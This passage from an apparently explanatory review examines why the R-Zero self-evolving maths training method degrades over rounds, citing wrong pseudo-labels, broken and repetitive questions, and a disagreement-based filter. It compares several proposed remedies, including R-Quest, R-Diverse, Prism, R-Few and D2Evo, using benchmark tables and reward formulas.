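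*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) and *D2Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also report that R-Zero's scores began to fall, in shorter runs. The table gives the average maths scores in percent, with the original results from Huang and colleagues in the first row.

| Source | Parameters | Before training | Best round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 4 billion | 42.57 | 49.12 (round 3) | 46.52 (round 4) |
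| *R-Diverse* | 4 billion | 42.58 | 49.1 (round 3) | 42.9 (round 5) |
| *R-Diverse* | 8 billion | 49.18 | 54.7 | 53.1 (round 5) |
| *D2Evo* | 4 billion | 43.87 | 47.17 (round 1) | 46.91 (round 3) |
| *D2Evo* | 8 billion | 47.24 | 51.87 (round 1) | 50.41 (round 3) |
| *Questioning the Questions* | 4 billion | 46.17 | 49.10 (round 3) | 34.60 (round 10) |

The same 4-billion-parameter model has starting scores from 42.57% to 46.17%, presumably because the teams prompt and grade it differently, so only the changes within a row mean much. Larger models seem to decline later. In Huang and colleagues' runs, a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored highest after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model after three.

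### Wrong answers

Huang and colleagues checked R-Zero's pseudo-labels against GPT-4o's answers on 200 questions from each round. The labels were right 79% of the time in round one, 69% in round two and 63% in round three. With Gemini as the reference, accuracy was lower and fell faster, from 71.0% to 48.8% over the same rounds and to 42.2% in the fourth.

When the majority answer is wrong, training makes it more common. If five of the learner's ten answers make the same mistake and three are right, each copy of the mistake scores +0.5 and each right answer −0.5, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The right answer becomes rarer, so the next vote favors the mistake even more.

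Encouraging the learner to explore more varied answers only partly helps. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that exploration can keep more correct answers among the samples, but the paper gives no method for correcting a wrong majority or repairing a model whose answers have already collapsed.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. Their smallest model began to get worse when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 48.8% of its labels were right. They suspect that training only on self-written data degrades models more broadly.

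The comparison is less decisive than it looks because the 70.6% appears to come from the round that produced the small model's best score. When that model's score first fell, 53.4% of its labels were right, compared with 42.2% for the larger model when its score first fell. Both models declined when roughly half their labels were wrong, though the exact threshold differed.

### Broken questions

Many of R-Zero's later questions can't be labeled correctly because they have no single right answer. For example, a question might ask for two positive whole numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 30, although the product can't exceed 25. Another might ask how many ways four people can sit at a round table. The answer is 24 if the seats are numbered and 6 if only the order around the table matters.

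Li and colleagues collected 1,317 broken questions from R-Zero's first five rounds. Of these, 28.9% were contradictory, 27.5% had no solution, 23.9% were ambiguous and 13.7% were missing information. To measure how common broken questions are, they sampled 200 new questions from each round and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether each was valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five.

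R-Zero's difficulty filter made this worse. Of the round-five questions that passed it, only 27.64% were valid. That percentage matches 34 valid questions out of 123 that passed, from the sample of 200. If those are the counts, the filter kept 43% of the valid questions and 74% of the broken ones.

In this replication, the filter kept questions on which 30% to 80% of the learner's answers agreed. A valid question leaves that range once the learner can solve it reliably, because nearly all the answers then agree. The round-table question can stay in the range forever, since a learner that does both calculations correctly still has to guess which one is intended. An impossible question can also split the answers if different attempts ignore different conditions. As the learner improves, valid questions drop out and broken ones remain, much as a mislabelled picture keeps its high loss in a fixed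 bank. The tester's reward makes this worse because it is highest when half the answers agree.

The filter still does some good, as Huang and colleagues found when they removed it, because it discards questions whose answers scatter widely.

#### Repairing the questions

To test whether broken questions cause damage, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two sets of 1,273 questions with matched settings. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were broken in one set. In the other, GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them, keeping the topic and changing the difficulty as little as possible.

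The two models scored about the same at first, but the gap between them then grew. The model trained on the repaired questions finished with an average of 49.91% on the seven maths benchmarks, compared with 46.54% for the model trained on the originals. The untrained model averaged 46.17%, so the broken questions removed nearly all the benefit of training.

The gap of 3.37 points is the best evidence that question quality contributes to the decline. But a repaired question also gives the learner something useful to practise, so the experiment both removes bad material and adds good material. A third run on the 766 valid questions alone would separate the two effects.

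Broken questions can't explain the whole decline. In round ten, 49.0% of R-Zero's questions were valid, up from 39.5% in round five, yet the learner was far worse. Some of that increase could be chance, given samples of 200. But even on valid questions, only 2.06% of the pseudo-labels were correct in round ten. Missing answers count as wrong, so some of these errors may come from a learner that no longer finishes its answers properly. The learner still scored 34.60% on the benchmarks, so it hadn't lost all its ability in maths.

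#### A loop that amplifies errors

Bad questions can lead to more bad questions, because the learner trains on them and its answers then determine the next round's labels and the tester's reward. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studied this loop using tasks that a program can check, and added errors to the checks. Theory for a fixed set of tasks predicts that a model keeps learning as long as the checker does better than chance, but in the loop, performance collapsed even when the checker met that condition. A strict filter on the training data prevented the collapse whatever the reward, and none of the rewards tested prevented it without the filter.

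R-Zero's filter selects for disagreement and can't detect invalid questions. A better reward for the tester may therefore do little good if invalid questions still reach the learner.

### Repetition

Even valid questions stop being useful if they keep repeating the same task. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol sort 200 of R-Zero's round-five training questions by mathematical task, ignoring differences in wording and numbers. The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample. In a similar analysis of all five rounds, the share of the five largest types rose from 17.0% to 69.0%.

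R-Zero's penalty for repetition misses much of this because it clusters questions using BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. Rewording a question or changing its notation can move it into another cluster. BLEU split the largest type in the sample into 22 clusters. If a type fills 44% of a batch, each of its questions should get a penalty of 0.44, but if BLEU splits the type evenly into 22 clusters, each gets a penalty of only 0.02.

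The penalty also covers only the current batch, so the tester can bring back questions from earlier rounds. In *R-Diverse*, GPT-4o compared each of R-Zero's new questions with the three most similar earlier ones. The share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84%, while R-Zero's repetition penalty fell.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) found the same narrowing with a different measure. A language model converted each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Mishra sorted the lists into 128 clusters. The untrained model's questions covered 89 clusters, while R-Zero's covered 65. One cluster held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average, and almost all of them asked for the smallest $n$ that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

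Simple measures of variety can hide this. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tracked the variety of two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions. The questions' score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then rose again. But the questions were becoming much longer, and longer texts contain a wider range of word pairs even if the task is the same.

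The longer questions were harder for a fixed model to answer, but Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the questions' length rather than to deeper reasoning. A rising failure rate on later tests therefore doesn't show that a tester has learned to write more demanding maths.

Repetition could also explain why gains stall before they reverse. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once a model has learned all it can from its questions, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own outputs.

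### R-Quest

Li and colleagues propose R-Quest, a method that teaches the learner to reject broken questions. They sampled questions from R-Zero's first five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol decide which were valid and answer the valid ones. After checking the answers, they had 2,240 questions and used 1,943 for training. In a short first phase, the learner earned 1 point for a right answer or for correctly replying "INVALID", lost 0.5 for rejecting a valid question, and usually got 0 for any other mistake.

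The rounds then begin. The learner judges each new question nine times and, if it passes, answers it ten times. An unchanging copy of the original model also compares the question with eight others from the same batch. The tester's reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}\tfrac12-u & \text{if } u>\tfrac12\\[4pt] g\,\min(s,\,1-s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $u$ is the share of judgements that reject the question and $s$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The factor $g$ is 1 if none of the eight comparisons finds the same kind of task, and 0 if any does.

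A valid, new question that splits the answers evenly gets a reward of 0.5, and a repeated one gets 0. A question rejected in six of the nine judgements gets −0.17.

Eight comparisons are enough to discourage common types. If a type makes up a share $p$ of the other questions in the batch, a question of that type has about a $(1-p)^8$ chance of passing. The chance is 43% for a type with a 10% share and 6% for one with a 30% share. Doubling the number of comparisons made the questions more varied but lowered the learner's scores, perhaps because it also blocked harder versions of familiar problems.

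R-Quest's average reached 51.64% within five rounds and 51.92% in round ten, 5.75 points above the untrained model. It scored higher in every round than R-Zero did at its peak. The share of valid questions rose from 88.0% in round one to between 94.5% and 97.5% from round four on. Pseudo-labels on valid questions were still right 54.69% of the time in round ten.

Li and colleagues also ran ten rounds with each check removed in turn. Performance eventually collapsed without the validity check, but it declined more gently without the novelty check and stayed above that of the untrained model. Broken questions therefore seem to do more long-term damage than repetition.

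It is less clear that R-Quest works by removing them. A version whose judge stopped learning after the first phase reached a best maths average of 49.93%, slightly below the 50.27% reached with no validity check. In the full method, annotated questions from the first phase make up 10% of each round's training data, so the learner keeps practising on answers from a stronger model. Those answers may matter as much as the filter.

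The judge also makes many mistakes. On held-out questions in round ten, it rejected 86.36% of the broken ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on broken and valid questions, was 72.93%, which implies that it accepted only 59.5% of the valid ones. A tester can always write more questions, so losing valid ones is acceptable unless the judge mostly rejects the hard ones.

### Other ways to keep the questions useful

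R-Diverse lowers the tester's reward when a question resembles others in the same batch or in earlier rounds. To compare questions, a code-writing model turns each one into a short program, and a second model converts the program into a list of numbers. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits can count as a repeat of one about cars and wheels, because the two can produce nearly the same program. Old questions also make up 30% of the learner's training data, to stop it forgetting them.

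With the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse's average rose in all five rounds, from 42.58% to 52.59%. Removing the memory penalties and the old training questions lowered the final score by 2.97 points, and going back to BLEU lowered it by 2.09. The version that Li, Huang and colleagues rebuilt from R-Diverse's published description gained much less, rising from 46.17% to 49.82%.

Prism, Mishra's method, rewards the tester for covering neglected topics. It multiplies the reward for suitable difficulty by

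$$1+5\,e^{-n_c/\bar n}$$

where $n_c$ is a running count of questions in the same cluster and $\bar n$ is the average count across clusters. The multiplier is 6 for an empty cluster, 2.84 for an average one and almost exactly 1 for the cluster with 50 times the average. These counts carry over from one round to the next. Prism's questions covered 107 of the 128 clusters, and the extra calculations added only 1.7% to the training time.

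The evidence that this improves the learner is weaker. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Prism scored 81.02%, compared with 79.60% for R-Zero. But changing the 5 in the formula to 1 or 8 lowered Prism's score to 78.32% and 78.80% respectively, both below R-Zero's. Mishra describes the R-Zero baseline as a new implementation, yet all seven of its benchmark scores match the published ones exactly, which would be very unlikely in a new run.

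Yu and colleagues' method, R-Few, adds human examples to the training. The tester sees up to five of them each time it writes a question, and the learner also trains on them. R-Few takes these examples from 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions gathered from the web. Question length and variety stayed stable during training. With 5% of the collection, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on nine maths and general benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for R-Zero and 56.0% for a model trained on the whole collection. With the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Few scored 3.6 points below a model trained on the whole collection.

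*D2Evo* starts from real maths problems too, choosing ones that the current learner finds moderately difficult. The tester writes variations on them, and GPT-5.2 checks the pseudo-labels before the learner trains. In a separate check of the 4-billion-parameter tester's questions, the share with correct pseudo-labels rose from 64.5% to 76.5% over three rounds, even though the questions became harder for the original model. Zhang and colleagues used the final learner to label the questions from every round, so the improvement came from the questions, not a better learner. Label accuracy doesn't have to fall as questions get harder, at least when the tester has good examples to follow.

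The table compares the five remedies on Qwen3-4B-Base. Scores are average percentages on maths benchmarks, except for R-Few, whose average includes general reasoning.

| Method | What it takes from outside | R-Zero | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Quest, best of five rounds | GPT-5.6-Sol's annotations of 2,240 questions | 49.10 | 51.64 |
| R-Diverse | A 7-billion-parameter code model and a code encoder | 49.07 | 52.59 |
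| Prism | 12,500 problems from the MATH training set and a model that represents their meaning | 49.93 | 52.52 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 human examples | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| D2Evo | About 1,400 real problems and label checks by GPT-5.2 | 47.17 | 51.35 |

All of these methods need something to start from. R-Quest needs annotations from a stronger model and a set of questions from R-Zero runs before the rounds begin, but it doesn't need the stronger model after that. Prism needs human-written problems to define its topics, although it doesn't train the learner on them.

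The methods improve on R-Zero by 2.5 to 4.2 points, a range too narrow to rank them when their set-ups differ. Prism ran for four rounds, D2Evo for three and R-Diverse for five, so those experiments don't show whether the methods would avoid a fall like R-Zero's by round ten. For maths questions, R-Quest has the strongest evidence of lasting improvement.

It takes less work to add a check on how the votes split. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps majority-vote labels but filters questions by difficulty and by the ratio of votes for the two most common answers. This could catch the round-table question, where two answers are about equally popular, but not a broken question on which the learner always makes the same unstated assumption.

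### Valid questions of the wrong difficulty

Self-written tests can become too easy or too hard even when impossible questions are removed. In *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, a student report for a Stanford course, Allen and Stäblein trained a tester to write puzzles in which the learner combines given numbers to reach a target number. A program checked that each puzzle had a solution. When the tester learned quickly, its puzzles became so easy that the learner solved almost all of them. With a slower-learning tester and a different reward, the puzzles became too hard. On the training steps that had solvable puzzles, the learner succeeded in only about 17% of attempts, compared with an intended rate of 40%.

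The model had only 0.5 billion parameters and the runs weren't repeated, so these failures show what can happen rather than what usually does.

### How far the findings extend

The language models in these experiments have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones. A larger model might write fewer broken questions and recognise more of the ones it does write. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that size delays the decline, but they don't show whether a much larger model would avoid it.

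Nearly all the self-written questions are about maths, where most valid questions have one answer that a program can compare with a reference. R-Quest's maths training also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on two programming benchmarks from 58.79% to 62.69%, so the benefits can spread to another subject. But the same checks might not work if the tester wrote programming tasks or requests for advice.

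The figures for valid questions also depend on another model's judgement. GPT-5.6-Sol annotated the questions used to teach R-Quest's learner what to reject, then judged the questions that R-Quest's tester produced. If GPT-5.6-Sol wrongly accepts certain questions, the learner may have learned to accept them too, and the final figures of 94.5% to 97.5% would be too high. The benchmark scores don't depend on those judgements, so they are better evidence that R-Quest improved the learner.
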